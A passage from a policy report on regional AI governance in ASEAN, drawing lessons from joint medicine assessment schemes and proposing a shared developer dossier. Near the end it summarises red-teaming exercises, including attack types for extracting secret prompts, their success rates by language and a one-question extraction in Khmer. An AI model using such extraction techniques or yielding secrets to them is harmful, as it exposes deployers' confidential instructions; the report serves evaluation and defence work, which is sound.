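Mutual recognition removes duplicate checks by obliging one regulator to accept another's results. Under a 2002 agreement on electrical equipment, participating members accept test reports from listed laboratories, so a rice cooker that has passed a test in one country does not need the same test in another.

The 2009 agreement on medicine factories is more interesting for AI because of how it handles differences in capacity between members. Experts check each country's inspectorate against an international standard and list those that pass. Every member, including those whose own inspectorates have not yet qualified, then accepts inspection reports from the listed ones. Laos can therefore use a Singaporean inspection of a factory without first building an equally good inspectorate. An inspection report stays useful for some time because a factory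 keeps roughly the same equipment and procedures from month to month.

### Joint assessment of medicines

ASEAN regulators already had common requirements for medicine applications, but members applied or interpreted them differently. The regulators found this through a project they started with the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2015, according to the *ASEAN Joint Assessment Procedure for Pharmaceutical Products Public Announcement* from NPRA, Malaysia's medicines regulator. In response, they began assessing medicines jointly.

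At least three ASEAN regulators must volunteer to assess each medicine. The company uploads its dossier to a WHO platform, and the regulators divide the work, combine their questions and write one report. Each country then makes its own decision and charges its usual fee. The regulators also see the assessments that a trusted authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, has already written. The faster procedure set out by ASEAN (2022) normally requires prior approval from two such authorities, so that ASEAN's reviewers can focus on checking that the medicine is the same product those authorities approved.

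NPRA's *Promotion of ASEAN Joint Assessment (AJA) and Abridged regulatory pathways in Malaysia* (2025) lists the reviews that regulators had completed by October 2025:

| Year | Medicine for | Regulators taking part | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Malaria | 7 | About two years |
| 2020 | Malaria | 4 | Less than a year |
| 2022 | Prevention of HIV | 5 | About a year |
| 2023 | Multiple sclerosis | 6 | About seven months |
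| 2024 | Diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease | 5 | About nine months |

Two more reviews were under way. Seven medicines in eight years is few for a region of ten regulators, although the later reviews were faster than the first. Malaysia registered its first medicine through the procedure only in 2023, when it approved an HIV prevention medicine, according to The Star's *HIV preventive drugs first to be approved by DCA* (2023).

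Por, Taqieddin and colleagues at Roche, the Swiss company that applied for the multiple sclerosis review, published the most detailed account, *Optimizing ASEAN Joint Assessment*. They report that the joint review took 175 days, excluding the time Roche spent answering questions. Including the national decisions, approval took seven to nine and a half months. Regulators sent Roche one joint list of 14 questions and seven more individually, fewer than the company expected from separate applications.

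The joint route was faster than the standard national procedures, but Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have national routes for medicines that a trusted regulator has approved, and those would have been faster still. Thailand was the only one of the four deciding countries where the joint route was the quickest option. A company in a hurry would therefore often do better to apply to each country separately. Cambodia and Laos gained experience by helping with the review, but they never registered the medicine because Roche had no legal entity there, so their patients did not get it through this procedure.

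Roche then tried the procedure for later changes to the same medicine. Lee, Vargas and colleagues, in *ASEAN Joint Assessment*, give these approval times for one set of changes:

| Country | Usual national route | Joint route, including national decision |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 11.8 months | 4.7 months |
| Philippines | 9 months | 6.3 months |
| Indonesia | 2.0 months | 2.8 months |

Indonesia was slower because its rules did not yet recognise joint assessment, so its officials carried out a full national review in parallel. The Philippine regulator accepted the joint findings without further questions. These results cover one product from one company, Roche, which wants regulators to expand the procedure. Still, the Indonesian figure does little to support Roche's case, and the cause of the delay would be easy to fix by changing national rules.

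### Investment funds, data contracts and smoke

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand started the scheme for investment funds without waiting for the other members. They agreed on common standards in October 2013 and opened the scheme in August 2014, and the Philippines joined later. A fund that meets the standards in its home country gets a quicker decision from the regulator in another participating country. The scheme began quickly because the three founding regulators already supervised large fund industries, but only a handful of funds were offered in another country in its early years. Faster approval could not create demand for the funds, and managers still needed local distributors, faced different tax rules and competed with European funds that already sold well in Singapore.

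The model contract clauses for data transfers, which ASEAN's digital ministers approved in January 2021, required even less from governments. A company in Manila that sends customer data to a contractor in Bangkok can copy the clauses into their contract, which then obliges the contractor to protect the data and report a breach. Companies may adapt the clauses and don't need regional permission to use them. The clauses gained legal value where national regulators recognised them, as Singapore's and Thailand's have. Nobody publishes a count of the contracts that contain them. Similar clauses on AI model updates would save each bank from drafting its own, if suppliers agreed to sign them.

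The haze agreement has more legal force than the clauses but a worse record. Members signed it in 2002, after smoke from forest and peatland fires had repeatedly spread across the region. It took effect in 2003 without Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, and Indonesia ratified it only in 2014. Some of the worst haze on record came in 2015, and the World Bank estimated Indonesia's losses at about $16 billion. The agreement requires members to prevent fires, share information and respond to their neighbours' requests. But it sets no penalties, members settle disputes by negotiation, and a country usually needs the affected state's consent before it can send help.

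Singapore lost patience and passed its own law in 2014, which lets it fine foreign companies up to S$2 million for causing haze in Singapore. After the 2015 fires it sent notices to several companies based in Indonesia, but it secured no convictions in the years that followed. Its officials needed evidence and witnesses from Indonesia, and the Indonesian government objected to Singapore pursuing Indonesian citizens. A regulator investigating a training run in California would face the same difficulty, and it could not use satellite images to observe the run as it could with a fire.

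### The Caribbean Regulatory System

The Caribbean Regulatory System reviews medicines for the 15 members of the Caribbean Community, which have a combined population of about 17 million. Many of these countries are too small to employ enough specialists. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* advises countries like these to carry out fewer regulatory functions and share work where they can.

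The Caribbean staff accept only medicines that a trusted authority has approved, such as the American or Brazilian regulator, or that WHO has checked. They do not repeat the original scientific review, but they confirm that the product is the same one and examine selected parts of the dossier, including whether the medicine stays stable in a hot climate. They then recommend the medicine, and each government has 60 days to decide.

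*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) found that the median time to a recommendation rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The only full-time technical officer had left in December 2017, and the replacement started in March. The applications also became harder, because fewer of the medicines came through WHO. An office this small can be very efficient, but losing one officer can slow the service for the whole region.

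By June 2025 the office had recommended 353 products and shared 742 safety reports, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). The office had a programme manager, a technical officer and an administrative assistant. National use was very uneven in the agency's three examples: Guyana had registered 164 of the recommended products, Haiti five and the Bahamas two. Guyana uses the system alongside its own procedure, particularly when its staff are too busy to meet their 120-day target.

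Funding is a recurring problem. The Gates Foundation paid for the office at first through a grant, which company fees were meant to replace. Asin (2018), in *CRS Status, Main Challenges, Future Outlook*, noted that companies had less reason to comply because they sold so little in the region, and that people there were not used to paying regulatory fees. Small ASEAN members would have the same problem with AI developers.

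### The African Medicines Agency

African regulators worked together in smaller groups before they had a continental agency. In East Africa, they divided the work by country: Tanzania led the evaluation of medicines, Uganda inspections, Rwanda information systems and Kenya quality management. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven of West Africa's fifteen regulators reviewed medicines and all fifteen could use the results. Its survey of 23 regulators found that the most notable obstacle across the three regions it compares was the lack of a binding legal framework for regional approvals.

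A regional recommendation often led to few national registrations. In East Africa, no jointly reviewed product had been registered in more than five countries, according to *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*, and some manufacturers reported national delays of more than a year. Sometimes the company didn't want to do business in the remaining countries. In southern Africa, the median time to a joint recommendation ranged from five to 18 months depending on the year, according to the survey in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

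The African Union adopted the treaty for the African Medicines Agency in February 2019. It took effect in November 2021, after 15 states had ratified it, and the agency began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. Nigeria became the 34th member in October 2026 (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026). The agency opened its technical committees only that month (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026).

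The results so far come from a pilot that the agency's predecessor ran between 2023 and 2025. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *The African Medicines Agency*, give the figures:

| Stage of the pilot | Number |
|---|---|
| Products that manufacturers offered for review | 64 |
| Shortlisted | 24 |
| Assessed | 21 |
| Recommended | 12 |
| Rejected | 2 |
| Postponed | 7 |

The whole process took 194 to 208 days for each recommended product, just within the 210-day target. Côte d'Ivoire then approved a product in two working days, Tanzania in ten, Ghana in 21 and Zambia in 28. Other regulators went back to full national reviews, partly because their laws did not let them rely on the regional opinion. Delese Mimi Darko, the agency's director-general, co-wrote the paper, so its favourable conclusions call for some caution. But the paper discusses the obstacles frankly, and EMA's *African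 Medicines Agency (African Union)* confirms the main totals, although it describes the seven postponed products as withdrawn.

Africa's pilot also needed far more people than the Caribbean office. It used 78 assessors and 72 inspectors from national authorities, and received European and Gates Foundation funding. In *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026), Darko said that the agency adds little for common products such as paracetamol and should focus on vaccines and complex medicines, where expertise is unevenly spread. She also had to reassure national regulators that the agency would not replace them.

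The European Union can go further because its members have given it legal powers. A company whose medicine passes a central review can sell it in all 27 countries under a single EU authorisation. If a government ignores EU law, the European Commission can take that government to a court whose judgments are binding. ASEAN has no such institutions, so its schemes depend on each country changing its own rules and then following them.

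### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Much of this experience applies to AI. Regulators can agree on a file format before governments sign a treaty, a few trained people can read documents for many countries, and a safety warning is useful to a country that took no part in the investigation. The Indonesian and African cases also suggest that a shared review saves little time unless national law requires officials to use it.

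Product changes are harder to handle for AI than for medicines. The Caribbean office reviews changes to the medicines it has recommended and can withdraw its recommendation if a company fails to report them. ASEAN could attach the same condition to an AI model. But even the 4.7 months that Malaysia, after improvement, took to handle changes to one medicine is too slow for a developer that releases several models a year.

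Hosted AI models also differ from pumps in how they are delivered. The medical device directive already allows for software repairs over the internet, but the pump itself is shipped through an importer whose licence the regulator can suspend. A hosted AI model never passes through customs, and two hospitals could receive different versions at the same time. One advantage of remote delivery is that a developer can repair or withdraw a faulty model everywhere within hours, while a pump maker might have to find thousands of machines.

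The directive's method of classification also doesn't work for general-purpose AI models. A device with several intended purposes goes into the class that fits the most critical one, and the maker's label, instructions and advertising determine what those purposes are. A drug pump has one main job, but a general-purpose model can write a birthday poem or suggest a drug dose. Classifying such models by their most critical possible use would put nearly all of them in the highest class. Classifying them only by their advertised purposes would let developers obtain a low class by saying little about what the models are for. Vietnam's AI law avoids this problem by classifying the system built for a particular use, but it requires little of the company that made the model.

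Regulators also lack settled tests for AI models. Under the directive, a device that meets a recognised technical standard counts as meeting the matching safety principles, so the regulator does not have to decide for itself what makes a pump safe. An engineer can set the pump to five millilitres an hour and measure what comes out. There is no comparable accepted test of whether a model gives safe medical advice in Khmer, and a model that scores well on one set of questions may still answer the next patient badly.

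The medicine schemes save time mostly by using an approval from a stronger regulator. An AI regulator in Vientiane has no such approval to rely on, because neither the EU nor California approves frontier models before launch.

Medicine companies also apply to joint schemes because they generally need national approval to sell, as Roche did for its medicine in Laos. An AI developer may already have customers in Laos without having registered anything, so it doesn't need a faster approval. A voluntary regional review would attract developers only if it gave them something else they wanted, such as contracts with banks and ministries, or if national law required approval for the most important uses.

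## Choosing a legal form that ASEAN members can agree on

A regional review of AI models would need national laws to support it, but ASEAN cannot order its members to pass them. Members can choose among six legal forms, from a firmer guide to a treaty. The times in the table are estimates based on how long ASEAN took with its two AI guides and its earlier schemes for medicines, medical devices and haze.

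| Form | Decision needed | Likely time | Bargaining power gained | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger voluntary guide | Consensus of digital ministers | About a year | Almost none | Developers ignore it |
| Common dossier in national law | Regulators agree on a format, and each country adopts it | One to three years for the first countries | Substantial, because one file costs a developer less than several | Countries add their own extras |
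| Mutual recognition of assessments | Participants agree, then check one another's testers | Three to five years | Some, through lower costs | Few members have assessments to recognise |
| Smaller group that starts first | Consent of the group, or of all eleven under ASEAN minus X | One to two years | That of the group's own markets | Other members attract firms with lighter rules |
| Joint negotiation with developers | Participants agree on one list of demands | Six to twelve months | Large only if members would act on a refusal | A developer makes a private deal with one member |
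| Binding treaty | Consensus on the text, then ratification | Five to ten years | Largest, if members enforce it | Weak text, missing ratifications |

Governments can combine these forms. A small group could write a common dossier into their national rules while negotiating its contents with developers. This looks like the best option for the next two years because the group could take every step without waiting for all eleven members.

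### Consensus and ASEAN minus X

Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes consultation and consensus the basis of ASEAN's decisions. If members cannot reach consensus, their leaders may decide at a summit how to settle the question. The Charter does not specify that a majority would then be enough, and the leaders normally decide by consensus too, so this clause does little to help a majority overcome other members' objections.

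Article 20(3) is more useful because it preserves any decision method that members have written into another ASEAN agreement. Members could therefore agree once, by consensus, to let a committee of regulators update the dossier's list of tests by a two-thirds vote. A single government could not then delay a new test for cyberattacks.

Article 21(2) contains the ASEAN minus X formula, which lets some members carry out an economic commitment before the others, but only "where there is a consensus to do so". For example, all eleven might agree to the dossier, with seven starting in 2028 and four in 2031. Because the formula requires consensus, Cambodia could refuse the dossier and also stop the others from using the formula to go ahead.

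The formula also covers only economic commitments. A condition on selling an AI service probably counts as one, but a duty to report that a model has broken into a ministry's server looks more like a security matter. A reluctant member could argue that the formula does not apply to that duty.

Changing these rules would be even harder, because a Charter amendment needs consensus at a summit and then ratification by every member. The Cebu Protocol of May 2026 (ASEAN, 2026) changes only the list of members, the flag and the emblem to reflect Timor-Leste's entry, but it still needs ratification by all eleven members.

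### Acting outside ASEAN procedure

ASEAN governments can make agreements among themselves without the other members' permission. Four of them belong to the CPTPP trade agreement, and Singapore has signed its own digital agreements with several countries. Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam could likewise agree within a month to accept the same AI dossier.

| | ASEAN minus X | Separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
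| Who must consent | All eleven members | Only the participants |
| Subjects | Economic commitments | Any |
| Who can take part | ASEAN members | Also outsiders, such as Japan |
| Money | ASEAN's secretariat, which members fund in equal shares | Whatever participants agree, including fees from developers |
| Disputes | ASEAN's procedure for economic agreements, unless the text provides another | Whatever participants agree |

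Laos pays the same yearly contribution to the ASEAN secretariat as Singapore, so a regional AI office inside the secretariat could grow only as fast as the poorest members could afford. A separate group could let Singapore pay more, or charge developers a filing fee.

If only some members act, there are political drawbacks. Article 41 of the Charter commits members to coordinate their external relations and try to develop common positions, and those left out may complain that a small group is setting rules for the region. The group can reduce these objections by publishing its drafts, reporting to ASEAN's working group on AI and letting any member join later on the same terms.

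Participating governments would also do better to negotiate jointly with developers outside ASEAN procedure. The Charter lets ASEAN conclude agreements with countries and with international organisations and institutions, but it does not mention companies. Each participating government could more simply sign the same short agreement with a developer such as OpenAI. The agreements should include a clause that gives every participant any better term offered to one of them. Otherwise a developer could offer Singapore a testing laboratory in exchange for dropping the demands its neighbours care about.

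### What each member wants

Singapore profits from hosting foreign technology companies' regional offices, and it is building an industry that tests AI systems. In 2025 a government-backed pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms. Singapore therefore has reason to support common tests, which would bring testing firms customers from across the region, and to be wary of heavy duties on developers, which might drive the regional offices elsewhere.

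Vietnam already has its statute. The country would gain if its neighbours imposed similar duties, because suppliers would then have less reason to prefer those markets to Vietnam's. But Vietnamese officials finished their list of high-risk systems only this summer and won't want to rewrite it to suit a regional format.

Indonesia and the Philippines have the largest consumer markets, with about 280 million and 115 million people, so a scheme without them has much less bargaining power. Indonesia blocked Grok on its own and may see little reason to share such decisions. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourcing firms that depend on foreign models would be among the first to object if a supplier withdrew.

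Malaysia competes with Thailand for data centres, so it is cautious about rules that investors dislike. It also wants to lead the region on AI safety, and a common dossier that resembled its own AI bill would help it do so.

Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have the fewest specialists and so would benefit most from reading other regulators' reviews. They worry about losing suppliers. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, quotes a Cambodian official who promised to "regulate, not strangulate" AI. These governments might accept a dossier that other countries compile and check, if it did not require them to set up new agencies.

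Gaps in data protection law complicate the sharing of incident reports. Only eight ASEAN members have such laws, according to Hazremi Hamid, who handles AI governance at ASEAN's secretariat (GovInsider, *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?*). Shared reports should therefore leave out the names of affected patients or bank customers.

### The temptation to stay out

Suppose Malaysia and Thailand are each deciding whether to require the dossier. The figures in this example are invented. If both countries require it, developers comply fully and the information is worth $6 million a year to each country. If only one does, developers send that country a less complete file worth $2 million a year, and they move offices and investment worth $7 million a year from that country to the other.

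| | Thailand requires the dossier | Thailand stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia requires the dossier | Malaysia 6, Thailand 6 | Malaysia −5, Thailand 7 |
| Malaysia stays out | Malaysia 7, Thailand −5 | Malaysia 0, Thailand 0 |

If Thailand joins in requiring the dossier, Malaysia gets 7 by staying out and 6 by joining. If Thailand stays out, Malaysia gets 0 by staying out and −5 by joining. Malaysia therefore does better by staying out in both cases, and so does Thailand. Both end up with 0, although each would get 6 if both joined.

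The best remedy is to attach the duty to customers instead of offices. A developer that sells to Malaysian banks would then have to file in Malaysia even if it moved its staff to Bangkok, so moving would save it very little. If this cut the value of the business that moves from 7 to 1, the table would change:

| | Thailand requires the dossier | Thailand stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia requires the dossier | Malaysia 6, Thailand 6 | Malaysia 1, Thailand 1 |
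| Malaysia stays out | Malaysia 1, Thailand 1 | Malaysia 0, Thailand 0 |

Now each country does better by requiring the dossier, whatever the other does.

A conditional start date would also help. If neither country's duty begins until both have adopted the rule, Thailand cannot gain 7 by holding back while Malaysia ends up with −5. However, Thailand could still adopt the rule and quietly fail to enforce it. Each regulator should publish how many developers have filed and what it did about those that had not.

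The group could also reserve some benefits for participants, such as a vote on the test questions. But it should send security warnings to every country in the region, because withholding them would put hospital patients at risk over their government's decision not to join.

Hamid takes this temptation seriously, warning that companies and even states can exploit the weakest rules in the region. But he also advises each government to make sure its own rules do not put it at a competitive disadvantage, and if all eleven follow that advice cautiously enough, none will move first. The danger is probably modest if the rules require only a dossier, because an investor choosing where to put a billion-dollar data centre cares far more about land, electricity and tax than about local-language tests that might cost $120,000. It would be greater if the rules required companies to hand over model weights.

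### Binding rules or flexibility

Trajano argues that growing risks call for more binding rules and that ASEAN should find out which members are technically ready to enforce them. She wants Singapore to lead, citing its record of enforcing its Cybersecurity Act, and warns that Singapore will set a bad example if it holds back. When her brief appeared in September 2025, no member had a general AI statute. Vietnam, which has far fewer specialists than Singapore, passed the first one within months.

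Kyle Dane Ballogan goes further in Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, calling for a regional agreement that would give members collective leverage and provide a safety net for the least prepared. Ballogan cites the haze treaty as proof that members can accept binding duties, which it is, but the fires of 2015 suggest that a treaty achieves little without enforcement. Ballogan also notes that in January 2024 the Speaker of the Philippine House, Martin Romualdez, said that in 2026 his country would present ASEAN with an AI framework based on a draft Philippine law. The Philippine Congress has still not passed such a law.

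Defenders of flexibility base their case on the differences between members. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that voluntary rules keep countries with little in common working together and give the weaker ones time to catch up. It acknowledges that this approach could become irrelevant if members don't follow through, so it proposes a regional review of how they apply the principles and a national AI office in each country.

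An article by Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, compares Vietnam's statute, Thailand's draft, Malaysia's proposal and Singapore's mix of guidance and existing laws (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*). All four share the principles in ASEAN's guides, which set a voluntary minimum, but they differ sharply on scope, risk classes, liability and institutions. Liu sees this as the ASEAN approach working largely as its members intended. On this view, the next task is to make the national systems work together without making them identical.

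Liu also finds that having a dedicated AI act is a poor measure of a country's ability to govern AI, which weakens the case for asking Singapore to pass one. Even without an AI act, the Monetary Authority of Singapore can issue legally binding notices to banks, and such a notice could require a bank to obtain the dossier before using a foreign model.

Trajano is nevertheless right that voluntary principles are not enough, because developers can ignore them. In a first group of members, each country could choose its own legal instrument, but all would ask developers for exactly the same documents. This would preserve most of the flexibility that its defenders want while still requiring developers to respond.

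Liu points out that some governments judge whether an AI system is trustworthy by its tests and oversight, and others by its country of origin. If one member excluded Chinese models under American pressure and another favoured them, a shared file in a common format would not settle the dispute. The group should agree at the start that each member may refuse a supplier on national security grounds, but must state that reason openly and not present it as a failed safety test.

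### The working group and the safety network

The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, whose national officials expanded the AI guide in 2025, would be the natural place to agree on a file format. According to Ballogan, its tasks are to coordinate national AI policies, develop guidance on generative AI and align ethical standards.

On 26 October 2025, leaders adopted a declaration to create a newer body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten states behind it, without Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN the same day. The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. It is meant to support the working group and senior digital officials by pooling expertise, guiding policy and bringing in universities,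 companies and foreign partners, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

Progress has been slow. In August 2025 ASEAN's secretary-general looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister announced that its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, 2026, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*). But in July the secretary-general was still promising formal establishment "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*), and there was no public confirmation of it by early December. A first group should use the network if it opens but not make its own timetable depend on it.

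### The November 2026 summit and Singapore's plans

At the Manila summit of 15–17 November, members adopted or approved at least 150 documents on subjects including AI and the digital economy, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN đang định hình tương lai khu vực* (2026). DEFA, which ministers had signed the day before the summit opened, was the most important for AI companies. Hamid said before the signing that negotiators were writing the seven principles of ASEAN's AI guide into it. If the signed text includes them, members could later add the dossier to DEFA as a protocol instead of negotiating a new treaty.

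The other announcements on AI concerned cooperation with foreign governments:

- Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, as Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026) reported.
- India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly in disaster management, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).
- Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) reported progress on AI cooperation with China.

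None of these announcements put a duty on AI companies. Japan's offer is probably the most useful to regulators, since Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024 and could help train testers.

ASEAN's leaders have lately been more interested in promoting AI use than in regulating it. In the chair's statement of the May 2026 summit, ASEAN (2026) looked forward to a declaration on AI for small businesses and welcomed a Philippine plan for a centre to help them adopt it. It also welcomed a shared computing facility open to all members. At 4.2 petaflops, the facility is far too small to train a frontier model, but regulators could use it to test open-weight models in local languages.

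Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, intends to continue in this direction. In June, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the priorities were getting more small firms, workers and governments to use AI well, making it easier to move data across borders, and aligning AI governance more closely (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore will also invest in language models and governance toolkits for the region. Teo cautioned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty" in which each country tries to own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications. She would rather countries kept the ability to govern AI and choose their own partners.

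Binding regional rules are not on that list. At the close of the Manila summit, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke of steps towards a single ASEAN market in which businesses can operate more easily across borders, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). A common dossier fits this agenda if its supporters present it as one file instead of several. Persuading Singapore to spend its year as chair on a treaty would be much harder.

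### A timetable for a first group

Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam would make a good first group. Vietnam has a statute, Malaysia is drafting one, and Singapore has capable regulators. All three belong to CPTPP, so they face similar limits on what they can require. Together they produce over a third of the region's output with only about a fifth of its people. If bargaining power followed output, they would hold about $14 million of the $40 million in leverage over one supplier in the earlier example, which is more than enough for a request costing a few hundred thousand dollars.

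| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Each country names one responsible office. The three publish a draft dossier and send it to the ASEAN working group. |
| April–May 2027 | Developers, banks, hospitals and small firms comment. Trade lawyers check the draft against DEFA and CPTPP. |
| June 2027 | The three regulators sign a memorandum on the format, which needs no ratification. |
| July–December 2027 | At least five developers, including one from China, file voluntarily. The regulators jointly negotiate the missing items. |
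| November 2027 | Singapore reports the results to ASEAN's leaders and invites other members to join. |
| January 2028 | The duty begins on the same day in all three countries. |
| January 2029 | The group reviews the scheme. If five or more members use it, they propose it to ASEAN as an economic commitment under ASEAN minus X. |

The voluntary trial should start with contacts, notices of model changes and incident reports. Vietnam has a particular reason to want results by September 2027, when its banks' existing high-risk systems must comply with its AI law. If the trial has produced results by then, a Vietnamese bank could use the developer's file to complete its own file.

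In January 2028 the duty would take a different legal form in each country. Singapore could issue notices to banks and use its powers over other licensed institutions. Vietnam could accept the dossier as part of the technical file it already requires for high-risk systems. In both countries the local institution would have to obtain the documents from the developer. Malaysia could bind the developer directly, if its new law allows that.

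If Malaysia's bill does not pass in time, its central bank and health ministry could begin with the institutions they already supervise, and the duty on developers could follow when the law takes effect. The group should also keep trying to recruit Indonesia or the Philippines during 2027. Either country has more consumers than Malaysia and Singapore combined, and both could begin through their financial regulators without waiting for an AI law.

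## Testing systems and responding to breaches

A developer can file every document in the dossier and still sell a model that misreads Thai, so somebody has to test the system itself. Five kinds of organisation could do this. The costs below are rough estimates because testers rarely publish prices.

| Tester | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records, weights, unreleased versions | Local files, and how staff use the answers | About $20,000 per language |
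| Foreign safety institute | Some unreleased models and versions with fewer safeguards, by agreement | Local products and most local languages | Nothing to ASEAN states if it shares results |
| Regional laboratory | Public versions, plus any access developers grant | Training records | $1–2 million a year for about ten testers |
| Accredited private tester (one whose competence a public body has confirmed) | One customer's product, with its instructions and filters | Faults in other customers' products | $20,000–200,000 per product |
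| Deployer | Real files, real staff and actual mistakes | Why the model fails, and what will change next | A few thousand dollars per test |

The testers with the most access to an AI system often have a reason to be lenient. The developer wants to sell it, the private tester wants to be hired again, and the bank or hospital adopting it may already have promised its board a launch date. A regional laboratory would be more independent but would have less access. With an ordinary account, its staff could count a model's mistakes in Khmer, but could not tell whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

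### Dangerous models and faulty products

Some tests look for general dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. These tests require specialists and secrecy. The results are much the same in Jakarta as in London, so ASEAN members would gain little by repeating work that the British institute has already done well.

Other tests check a product in the setting where people use it. The Thai bank Kasikornbank put a chatbot whose only job was to explain insurance and other benefits to employees through a Singaporean testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testers questioned it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about the Stock Exchange of Thailand, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that readers could take as investment advice, according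 to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). A test for biological weapons would not have found this fault, and the bank could limit it without the developer's help, for example by blocking questions about shares.

Southeast Asian regulators should spend most of their testing money on products. The main exception is testing safeguards in local languages. A safeguard against dangerous requests may work in English but fail in Burmese, and a British institute would need Burmese speakers to discover this.

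### Southeast Asian capacity and results

Singapore has most of the region's testing capacity. Its AI Safety Institute grew out of a university research centre that opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The media regulator IMDA and the data protection commission produced AI Verify. A companion toolkit called Moonshot runs sets of questions through language models and scores the answers. Moonshot is free, so a ministry in Vientiane could use it to test any model it can access.

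Other ASEAN members have gained experience through Singapore's red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In the first exercise, in November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, for stereotypes. Human reviewers accepted 1,335 attempts as successful, 69.4% of them in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Because this figure is a share of successes rather than a success rate, it would also rise if people tried harder in their own language.

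The second exercise, in January 2026, is more informative. More than 80 people from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to extract secret text from seven simulated applications. Each person attacked the same seven in English and in a regional language. IMDA (2026) grouped the attacks into four types and reported how often attempts succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
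|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in phrasing the system does not recognise | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Asking for the secret in an altered form, such as a code | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

GovInsider described the applications as far more secure in English, but only one row shows this. The third row shows lower security in English, and the fourth shows almost no difference. Participants may also have learned from attacking an application in one language before trying the other.

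The gaps between languages were sometimes very large. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the secret out of an application in English, but got it immediately in Khmer by asking whether the application knew any special words. Vietnamese participants finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their method worked much less well on systems in other languages. A good test result in Vietnamese therefore does not show that a model is safe in Malay.

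An international network of government institutes has also jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Malay was the only one native to Southeast Asia. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on topics such as crime and privacy, and people judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10–15% of English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some other languages. In Malay, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

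The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human judges in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The rate for Malay was no higher than 5%, but nobody has shown that an automatic judge is reliable in Lao or Burmese. Laboratories should keep paying native speakers to read at least a sample of the answers.

The network's next exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the part on fraud and leaks covered nine languages, none of them native to Southeast Asia. The gap is serious because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can send money or files to the wrong person.

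Researchers are building permanent tests as well. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM scores models in languages including Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) adds tests of how models respond to deliberate manipulation in Singapore's less widely supported languages, because earlier hate speech tests there had not examined this systematically.

The best current models may no longer have these weaknesses. The applications in the 2026 exercise ran on two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION, which each have 27 billion parameters and are far less capable than today's leading systems. Claude 3.5 is several generations old. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but none of these exercises measured by how much. The results are still directly relevant to a firm in Hanoi or Phnom Penh that builds on a small model because it is free.

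### Who controls a joint test

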